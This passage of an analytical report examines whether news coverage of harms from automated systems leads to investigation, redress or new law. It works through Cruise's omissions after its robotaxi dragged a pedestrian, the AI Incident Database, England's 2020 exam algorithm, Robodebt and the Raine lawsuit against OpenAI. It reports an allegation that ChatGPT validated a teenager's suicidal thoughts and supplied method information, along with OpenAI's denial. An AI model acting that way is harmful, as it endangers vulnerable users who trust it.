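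- **6:45 a.m.** Senior leaders discuss whether to correct what Cruise has told the press, and decide against it.

One person told Quinn Emanuel that the leaders thought they would "lose credibility" by editing a statement they had already agreed on. The head of communications wanted to avoid another round of stories, and later wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Staff kept showing the short video and giving out the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon. CNBC, ABC News and Engadget all published versions of it.

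Two days later a Forbes reporter asked Cruise about a local politician's claim that the robotaxi had dragged the woman. Cruise chose not to answer, again to avoid more coverage. Forbes published the claim on 6 October, apparently the first public report of the dragging.

### What officials saw and heard

Cruise briefed five groups of officials on 3 October. Its staff planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions.

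| Officials | What Cruise showed them | What Cruise told them about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | The full video, with connection problems | Nothing |
| NHTSA, the federal regulator | Part of the video, which kept freezing | Nothing |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars | Probably the full video, with interruptions; the DMV says the footage ended at the first stop | Nothing |
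| California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides | Nothing; a Cruise employee says he offered the video, and the official he phoned denies it | Nothing |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times, without problems | Confirmed it when they asked |

Before the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue". The team prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked about it, but the officials hadn't seen the movement and so were unlikely to ask. During the meeting, someone said the last thing anyone would want was for the car to move with a pedestrian underneath. Nobody from Cruise replied that the car had done this, and participants disagree about who made the remark.

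Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 that afternoon. About an hour later it filed the written report that companies must submit within a day of a serious crash. NHTSA requires this report to cover what happened before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the report, and the lawyers who reviewed it didn't correct the omission. In its ten-day report, Cruise repeated that account and stated that there were no updates. On 2 November it sent NHTSA a recall notice that described the car pulling the woman forward. It did not add the dragging to the crash reports until the next day, after General Motors had pressed for it.

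The DMV waited longer for the video. It asked for a full recording on 10 October, but three days later Cruise showed it a different video that lacked the camera angles that most clearly showed the impact and the dragging. DMV officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video the same day. By then the DMV had learned of the dragging from another government agency.

### How much did the headlines matter?

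Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's leaders were "fixated" on correcting the false story that their car had caused the crash. As a result, they told reporters and officials about the Nissan and omitted other important facts.

This explanation seems to fit Cruise's dealings with regulators better than its dealings with the press. Leaders knew about the dragging, considered disclosing it to the press and decided not to. Their messages show that they withheld it partly to keep it out of the news, so "fixated", which suggests they overlooked it, is a generous word. Staff do seem to have meant to reveal the dragging to regulators by playing the video. The team preparing for NHTSA chose the full version because they did not want to be accused of "hiding the ball". Worry about the headlines may help explain why nobody spoke up when the video failed. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, later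 wrote that the people giving the briefings were still pushing back against the idea that Cruise was responsible for hitting the woman.

The headlines do less to explain what Cruise left out of its written reports. By the time Cruise filed the ten-day report, the first stories were a week old and Forbes had already reported the dragging. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024), Cruise later reviewed its earlier crash reports and had to add details to four. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries, which presumably got far less coverage. Incomplete reporting therefore seems to have been partly a habit. The law firm's other explanations, such as poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, fit that habit better than the headlines do.

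The firm also concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that anyone at Cruise set out to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise would have gained little by hiding from the DMV a video that it sent to NHTSA the same day. But this conclusion does not rule out intent, especially since the firm never heard from the regulators. The firm found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging, and a forensic check did not show which video the DMV had seen.

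Federal prosecutors went further and charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise accepted responsibility for the charge in November 2024, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding, although the charge was about the written report and the firm's argument about intent relied mainly on the briefings. Companies can also have good reasons to settle a charge they might have beaten in court.

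### What Cruise lost, and why

The main consequences took a little over a year to unfold:

| Date | Consequence | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2023 | NHTSA opens an investigation | Cars' behaviour around pedestrians in four incidents |
| 24 October 2023 | DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | The car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose it |
| 27 October 2023 | Cruise tells NHTSA it is pausing driverless service in every city | Rebuilding public trust |
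| 2 November 2023 | Cruise recalls the software on 950 cars | Cars could pull over after a crash when they should stay still |
| November 2023 | Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, resigns | |
| December 2023 | Nine people leave, including senior leaders, and Cruise lays off 24% of its staff | For the nine, Cruise's poor response to the crash |
| September 2024 | $1.5 million civil penalty | Incomplete reports to NHTSA |
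| November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine | False report to NHTSA |
| December 2024 | General Motors stops funding the robotaxi business | Cost and growing competition |

The recall and the NHTSA investigation resulted from how the cars drove, and would probably have happened even if Cruise had disclosed everything on the first morning. Cruise's omissions led to both federal penalties and to a case that the utilities commission opened on 1 December 2023, which Cruise offered to settle for $75,000.

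The DMV suspended Cruise's permits both for the company's lack of candour and because it judged that the cars could not respond safely when a crash involved a pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel plays down the second reason by calling the suspension the "direct result" of a "self-inflicted wound". Bleich himself told a colleague that the DMV's main concern was the car's failure to tell a person from an object underneath it. Cruise might have kept some trust by being candid, but it might still have lost its permits.

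None of these agencies cited news coverage as a reason for its action. Coverage hurt Cruise indirectly, through the decisions the company made in response to it. The nationwide pause was the closest to a direct effect, since Cruise said it wanted to earn back public trust, but the DMV had already suspended Cruise's permits by then.

The end of the robotaxi business is harder to attribute to a single cause. *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes* (Testa, Ciacci and colleagues, 2026) puts Cruise's operating loss for 2023 at $3.48 billion. The two federal penalties add up to about 0.06% of that. Losing permission to carry passengers surely hurt Cruise far more than the fines, but the business was already expensive to run before the crash.

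News reports sometimes blurred these causes. The headline *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* (Chapman, 2024) attributes the $1.5 million penalty to the crash, so someone who read only the headline could think regulators had punished Cruise for hitting a pedestrian. The article's first sentence correctly explains that Cruise had failed to report the crash fully. *GM self-driving unit Cruise admits to submitting false report* (Shepardson, 2024) makes the dishonesty clear in the headline.

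### Cruise's posts and the public's replies

Testa and colleagues studied how Cruise talked to the public after the crash. They collected all 29 of its posts on X between 2 October 2023 and June 2024, along with 433 public comments on them. They sorted the posts by strategy, using a theory of crisis communication that says a company's response should depend on how much responsibility people assign to it for the crisis. They rated the comments as positive, negative or neutral with software that looks for emotional words.

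In early October, about 43% of the content of Cruise's posts blamed the Nissan's driver, more than any other type of content. In late October, Cruise began to explain and defend what its car had done, then posted nothing for almost five months. When it resumed posting in March 2024, it wrote mostly about new technology and improvements. The researchers did not classify any of the content as an apology.

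About 59% of the comments were positive, 21% negative and 20% neutral. Testa and colleagues use these figures and the low levels of anger and sadness to suggest that defensive messages can help a company early in a crisis when nobody is sure who is responsible. They describe the link as an association, not proof that the messages worked.

One problem with even that modest conclusion is that people who replied to the first posts were reacting to an account that left out the dragging. If they were forgiving, it may have been because they didn't know the fact most likely to anger them. A company that followed this example could win a few days of goodwill and lose much more when the omitted facts came out. The researchers themselves advise companies to contact regulators quickly and avoid assigning blame too early.

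Testa and colleagues also took some of Cruise's claims at face value when they classified posts. They give a late-October post as an example of corrective action. In it, Cruise said it had "proactively shared information" with regulators, including the full video. The utilities commission called the same claim misleading when Cruise made it in a blog post, because the commission did not receive a full account until 19 October.

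The 59% is also a poor estimate of public opinion. People who reply to a robotaxi company's posts probably include many enthusiasts, and some of the positive comments were about wanting the service back. The researchers acknowledge that software that counts words can easily misclassify sarcasm. Nearly two-thirds of the comments came on two days, 24 and 27 October, so they may reflect reactions to the suspension and the pause more than to the crash.

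The comments are more useful for showing what people wanted to know. In early October, about 27% of the coded discussion blamed self-driving cars, 20% blamed humans and 18% asked Cruise for more information. Some readers of the company's account had noticed that it was incomplete.

### What one crash can show

Cruise's messages are unusually good evidence that fear of coverage can lead a company to withhold facts about a harm. They do not show how often this happens, because few companies publish their private messages about a crash. Waymo's quick release of details about the Santa Monica collision is a weak counterexample, since those details favoured Waymo.

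The case also cannot show that accurate early stories would have made Cruise more open. If reporters had mentioned the Nissan from the start, executives would have had less to correct and might have spoken about the dragging sooner. But they might also have welcomed the milder coverage and kept quiet to preserve it.

Cruise's five briefings on 3 October allow a limited comparison. Its staff volunteered no more to the city officials than to anyone else, but this time the connection worked. Some of Cruise's own people were seeing the full video for the first time, and one described the moment the car moved again as a "jolt of lightning". When an official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, Cruise said yes.

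## Whether coverage leads to investigation, redress or new law

None of the agencies that punished Cruise cited news coverage as a reason. The press seems to have mattered more in some other cases, but heavy coverage does not guarantee a quick response. In 2020 England dropped an exam-grading algorithm four days after students got their results, but Australia kept an unlawful debt scheme going for more than two and a half years after a newspaper explained what was wrong with it.

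### Responses in the AI Incident Database

*From Incidents to Insights*, by Isabel Richards, Claire Benn and Miri Zilka, provides the broadest evidence. They analysed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database on 10 March 2025 and 4,743 reports about them, nearly all from the media. For each incident, they noted whether the database named a developer (who made the system) and a deployer (who put it to use), and whether these were the same. They also sorted the victims into eight overlapping groups, including users, employees, organisations and members of the public who had no way to avoid the system. The public suffered harm in 39% of incidents and users in 35%.

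Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged reports that contain a response from whoever was responsible. They had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents, or 5% of the total, when Richards and colleagues read them. Only five of the reports were official statements. One was a blog post about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Most of the others quoted a spokesperson, who often blamed somebody else, or described the reactions of victims, parents and politicians.

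Incidents with a known culprit were no more likely to have a response. A single organisation had both built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with a response. These shares imply the following response rates:

- **Same known developer and deployer:** about 16 of 433 incidents, or 4%.
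- **Neither known:** about 14 of 90 incidents, or 15%.

About 80% of the anonymous incidents involved deepfakes, and the responses came from people demanding action because they had nobody to pursue. In 2023, for example, students at a New Jersey high school allegedly shared AI-generated nude images of their classmates. Parents organised, police investigated, the state promised a new law and members of Congress reintroduced a bill. These all count as responses, although none came from whoever made the images, so they don't show that anonymous culprits are easier to hold to account. The timing of the tags may also matter, because editors began adding them in 2023 and may have missed responses to incidents from earlier years, when deepfakes were rarer.

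Richards and colleagues also found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get fuller responses than individuals do. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay offended users, but when one of its systems harmed an organisation, it opened an official inquiry within a month. The two harms were quite different and seven years apart, so the comparison is weak evidence of a general pattern.

The evidence about legal powers is a little better. In seven of the incidents that drew a response, the company that built and deployed the system had harmed its users. In three, authorities held the company to account under existing laws, such as those on trading and data. In the other four, the company mostly did little more than acknowledge the problem or temporarily switch off a feature. Victims of government systems got even less. The researchers found only one response to harm from these systems,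 in Detroit, where police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

### Harms that never made the news

Because the database is built from news reports, it leaves out harms that no journalist covered. Surprising and controversial events are more likely to be included, and almost all the reports are in English. The number of reports on an incident is also not a good measure of how much coverage it received. One volunteer who submits many reports told the researchers that the search stops when new articles add nothing or time runs out.

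The database leaves out cases that journalists didn't report, so it can't show whether coverage leads to accountability. Suppose similar systems harm 1,000 people, journalists report 100 of the cases, and 5 of those lead to an investigation. The database would contain only the 100 reported cases. If none of the other 900 leads to an investigation, coverage probably matters a great deal. If 45 of them do, the rate is 5% with or without coverage, and coverage may make no difference.

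Journalists uncover some harms that might otherwise stay hidden. Allaham and colleagues credit investigative reporters with helping to expose the Dutch childcare benefit scandal and the problems with COMPAS. They add that scholars first developed the idea of "algorithmic accountability" from such investigations. But organisations can keep harms out of the news, as Cruise tried to do after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian.

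### England's exam grades

When the pandemic stopped exams in 2020, teachers in England submitted the grades they thought their students would have got. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then used an algorithm to standardise them. On 13 August, students received their A-level results, which decide many university places. Nearly 40% of grades were lower than the teachers had proposed, according to Whieldon, a reporter at FE Week.

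Three days before the results, *A-Levels 2020* (2020), an article from the higher-education think tank HEPI, argued that students should be able to appeal simply because a grade was unfair. Ofqual had added some grounds for appeal on 6 August, but unfairness alone was not one of them.

The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had said that relying on teachers' grades "degrades every single exam result" (Lough, 2020, *U-turn will mean A-level and GCSE teacher grades stand*). On 17 August he accepted teachers' grades and apologised. Students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's, according to Ofqual's *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level* (2020). Nobody had to appeal or prove anything to get the higher grade, though some students may already have lost a university place.

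Reporters at the time attributed the reversal to pressure. Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades* describes a "screeching U-turn" after days of it. Williamson said, in PoliticsHome's *Downgraded A-Level and GCSE results ditched as Gavin Williamson U-turns*, that he had realised over the weekend that there were "unfairnesses" in the system. Ministers have a reason to prefer that kind of explanation to saying they gave in to bad press.

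The effect of the press coverage is hard to separate from that of other events that week. Students had their results and would have complained to schools and members of Parliament even without press coverage. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had also switched to teachers' grades before England did. English students were competing with students from those nations for some of the same university places, which would have made the algorithm difficult to defend even with less coverage.

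### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to find people who had claimed too much in benefits by hiding part of their pay. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the scheme took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 each, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported earning nothing. The government would demand some of her benefits back unless she could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old.

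Officials had reason to know this would go wrong. In 2014 the Department of Human Services found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those worked out by hand. Lawyers in another department had warned that the method might not be lawful. Both facts appear in a summary of the later royal commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

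The scheme was receiving heavy news coverage by the end of 2016, and some officials later described its intensity as unprecedented in their experience, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). In early January 2017 the journalist Peter Martin explained in The Sydney Morning Herald that dividing annual wages by 26 produced "consistently false estimates of debts". The prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, sent the article to Alan Tudge, the minister responsible. Tudge told his chief of staff that it had "the clearest critique", but assured Turnbull that the department did not simply spread people's income evenly across the year.

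The coverage did lead one official to question the legal basis for averaging. Barry Jackson, whose background was in property and procurement, was running the department while its head, Kathryn Campbell, was on leave. He noticed that colleagues defended averaging by saying they had always done it. On 6 January, replying to an email about that day's media commentary, he asked whether averaging was in the legislation or only in the guidelines. The department's lawyers made his question their top priority for the following week.

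They never gave him a final answer. The royal commission found that Campbell stopped the work because she was concerned that the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, might learn that the scheme was unlawful. (The National Anti-Corruption Commission, which has its own legal test, concluded in 2026 that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct.)

Media coverage was one of the reasons the Ombudsman's staff proposed an investigation of the robodebt scheme, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior government official intentionally misled the investigators. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, which gave the government a defence against criticism in the press.

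Tudge's office also gave journalists personal information about people who had complained. The New Daily (2023) reported that his former media adviser, Rachelle Miller, told the royal commission the office did this after other attempts to counter the criticism had failed. The commission called it an abuse of power that undermined the credibility of complaints, in a passage reproduced by the blog North Coast Voices. By July 2017 Tudge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families had named the scheme as a factor, but he did not order a full review.

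Legal advice given by the government's own Solicitor-General in September 2019 finally stopped the averaging. According to Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the scheme ended in 2020, after the Federal Court had found it unlawful. It had wrongly taken more than $750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023), or about $2,000 each. In *Beyond the fast and the furious*, a study of the news coverage, Coatney puts the eventual payout to victims at $1.8 billion.

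Holding individuals responsible took longer and achieved less. A new government set up the royal commission in 2022. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but it referred neither for prosecution, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal court.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle (Australian Government, *Government response*). But Kate Chaney MP (2026) was still calling for such a law on the day the corruption findings came out, more than nine years after Martin's article.

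### Deaths after chatbot use

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His death became national news four and a half months later, when his parents sued OpenAI. The lawsuit led to the coverage, not the other way round, and the family's side had prepared for it. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, describes in its *Litigation Case Study* how it advised the family's lawyers on the launch of the case.

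The parents allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts over several months and gave him information about methods, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025). OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT caused his death, saying that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). ChatGPT could have both validated his suicidal thoughts and urged him to seek help, and few people outside the case have read all the conversations.

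A lawsuit needs a defendant, so stories about one usually name who is allegedly responsible for the harm. The full headline of the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’* (2025) names OpenAI and attributes the claim to a lawsuit. Fortune (2025) quoted the family's lawyer as saying the trial would be about whether OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had rushed a dangerous product to market.

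Companies changed their products within weeks. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. In October Character.AI, which faced a similar lawsuit over another teenager's death, announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. That month California passed SB 243, which requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people sue if a violation harms them.

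In January 2025, before Adam Raine died, state senators introduced the bill that became the California law. News of his death may have helped the bill pass or affected its wording, but it cannot have prompted the bill. The earlier lawsuit against Character.AI, filed and widely reported in October 2024, is more likely to have prompted it.

That lawsuit had also made the legal threat more serious. The judge let most of the claims go ahead and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI therefore had a legal reason to change ChatGPT, apart from the news coverage. The Raines' own case was still open in March 2026, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, so no court had decided by then whether ChatGPT was partly responsible.

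### Why the outcomes differed

The gap between heavy coverage and a substantial response ranged from days to years:

| | Exam grades | Robodebt | Raine case |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the harm to heavy coverage | Same day | About 18 months after the scheme began | Four and a half months |
| From heavy coverage to a major change | Four days | More than two and a half years | About a month (parental controls) |
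| Redress | Higher grades, automatically | Refunds and compensation, after court cases | Undecided in March 2026 |

The amount of coverage does not explain this pattern. Nobody seems to have counted the stories in all three cases, but Robodebt, whose coverage officials called unprecedented, had the slowest response.

Identifiable victims were not enough either. Australian television interviewed people with Robodebt debts, and families spoke publicly about their relatives' deaths. The cases differed in how easily the government could turn the public against the victims. Ministers had spent years talking about welfare cheats, although the royal commission heard that fraud was minuscule. By contrast, a student who had never sat an exam could not be accused of cheating in it, and few people would blame a dead teenager for trusting a chatbot.

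The number of voters affected is a more promising explanation for the exam reversal, because so many families were angry on the same morning and could compare results. Robodebt also harmed hundreds of thousands of people, but its letters went out over several years, and a recipient who knew of no others might have assumed the mistake was their own. The number of people affected does not explain the chatbot changes, which followed a handful of reported deaths.

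Courts mattered most in Australia, but the department knew it could avoid a ruling by cancelling a disputed debt. In November 2016 its lawyers advised cancelling one man's entire $2,495 debt instead of defending it before a tribunal. They said that fighting the case would cost more than the debt and might bring up the averaging process. Cancelling a debt this way gives one person redress but denies everyone else the chance of a ruling. In England the government gave in without a court ruling.

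Existing law helped only when someone could enforce it. Robodebt was illegal from the beginning, but the law protected no one until the government's own lawyers and the courts said the scheme was illegal. The Raines could sue under ordinary wrongful death and product safety laws, without having to prove that software meant harm. That may matter because people are less likely to hold a company liable for intentional discrimination when an algorithm did the discriminating.

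The difficulty of backing down may explain more than any of these. Ofqual already had the teachers' grades and could switch to them quickly. Parental controls are cheap for a company of OpenAI's size. Abandoning Robodebt would have meant giving up savings the government was relying on to balance its budget, and admitting that it had taken money unlawfully. If difficulty is the main reason, coverage will be most effective against harms that are easy to fix, which are not necessarily the worst ones.

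Three cases are too few to show which explanations are right, because there are more explanations than cases and several overlap. The exam reversal, for instance, involved sympathetic victims, many angry voters and an easy solution all at once.

### How to tell whether coverage was the cause

Internal messages are the best evidence about a single case. The Robodebt emails show almost step by step how coverage prompted Jackson's question. After an ABC report, a minister asked for a "fact check", and officials kept saying in briefings that averaging was nothing new. Similar messages from Williamson's office over the weekend of 15 and 16 August 2020 might show whether he was reading newspapers, hearing from members of Parliament or looking at new data about the grades.

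Dates can rule out some claims about the effect of coverage, as they do with the California bill. They also make it less clear that coverage prompted the Ombudsman's investigation. His office had been tracking a high number of complaints since October 2016 and told the department on 20 December that it intended to investigate, before the coverage reached its peak. It might well have investigated with less press attention.

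To find out how much coverage matters in general, researchers would need a list of harms that does not come from the news, such as an ombudsman's complaint files. They could then compare complaints that arrived in quiet news weeks with similar ones that arrived during an election or natural disaster, when journalists had less room for them.

Suppose journalists cover 30% of 1,200 complaints from quiet news weeks and 10% of 1,200 from busy ones, and agencies investigate 16% and 12%, respectively. The coverage rate is 20 percentage points higher in quiet weeks, and the investigation rate is 4 points higher. Among complaints covered only because the week was quiet, coverage would therefore have raised the chance of an investigation by 4 / 20 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

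This method works only if a busy news week affects investigations through coverage alone. A flood that fills the newspapers could also keep officials too busy to investigate, so researchers would do better to use events that distract journalists but not regulators, such as the Olympics. They would also need many complaints. A study with 1,200 complaints in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference, but the entire AI Incident Database had only 962 incidents.

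Researchers would also have to follow each complaint for years and record whether the harm stopped, whether the victims got their money back and whether anyone had to explain what had happened. A study that only counted investigations would record the Ombudsman's 2017 inquiry into Robodebt as a success for the press, although the scheme went on taking people's money for more than two years afterwards.
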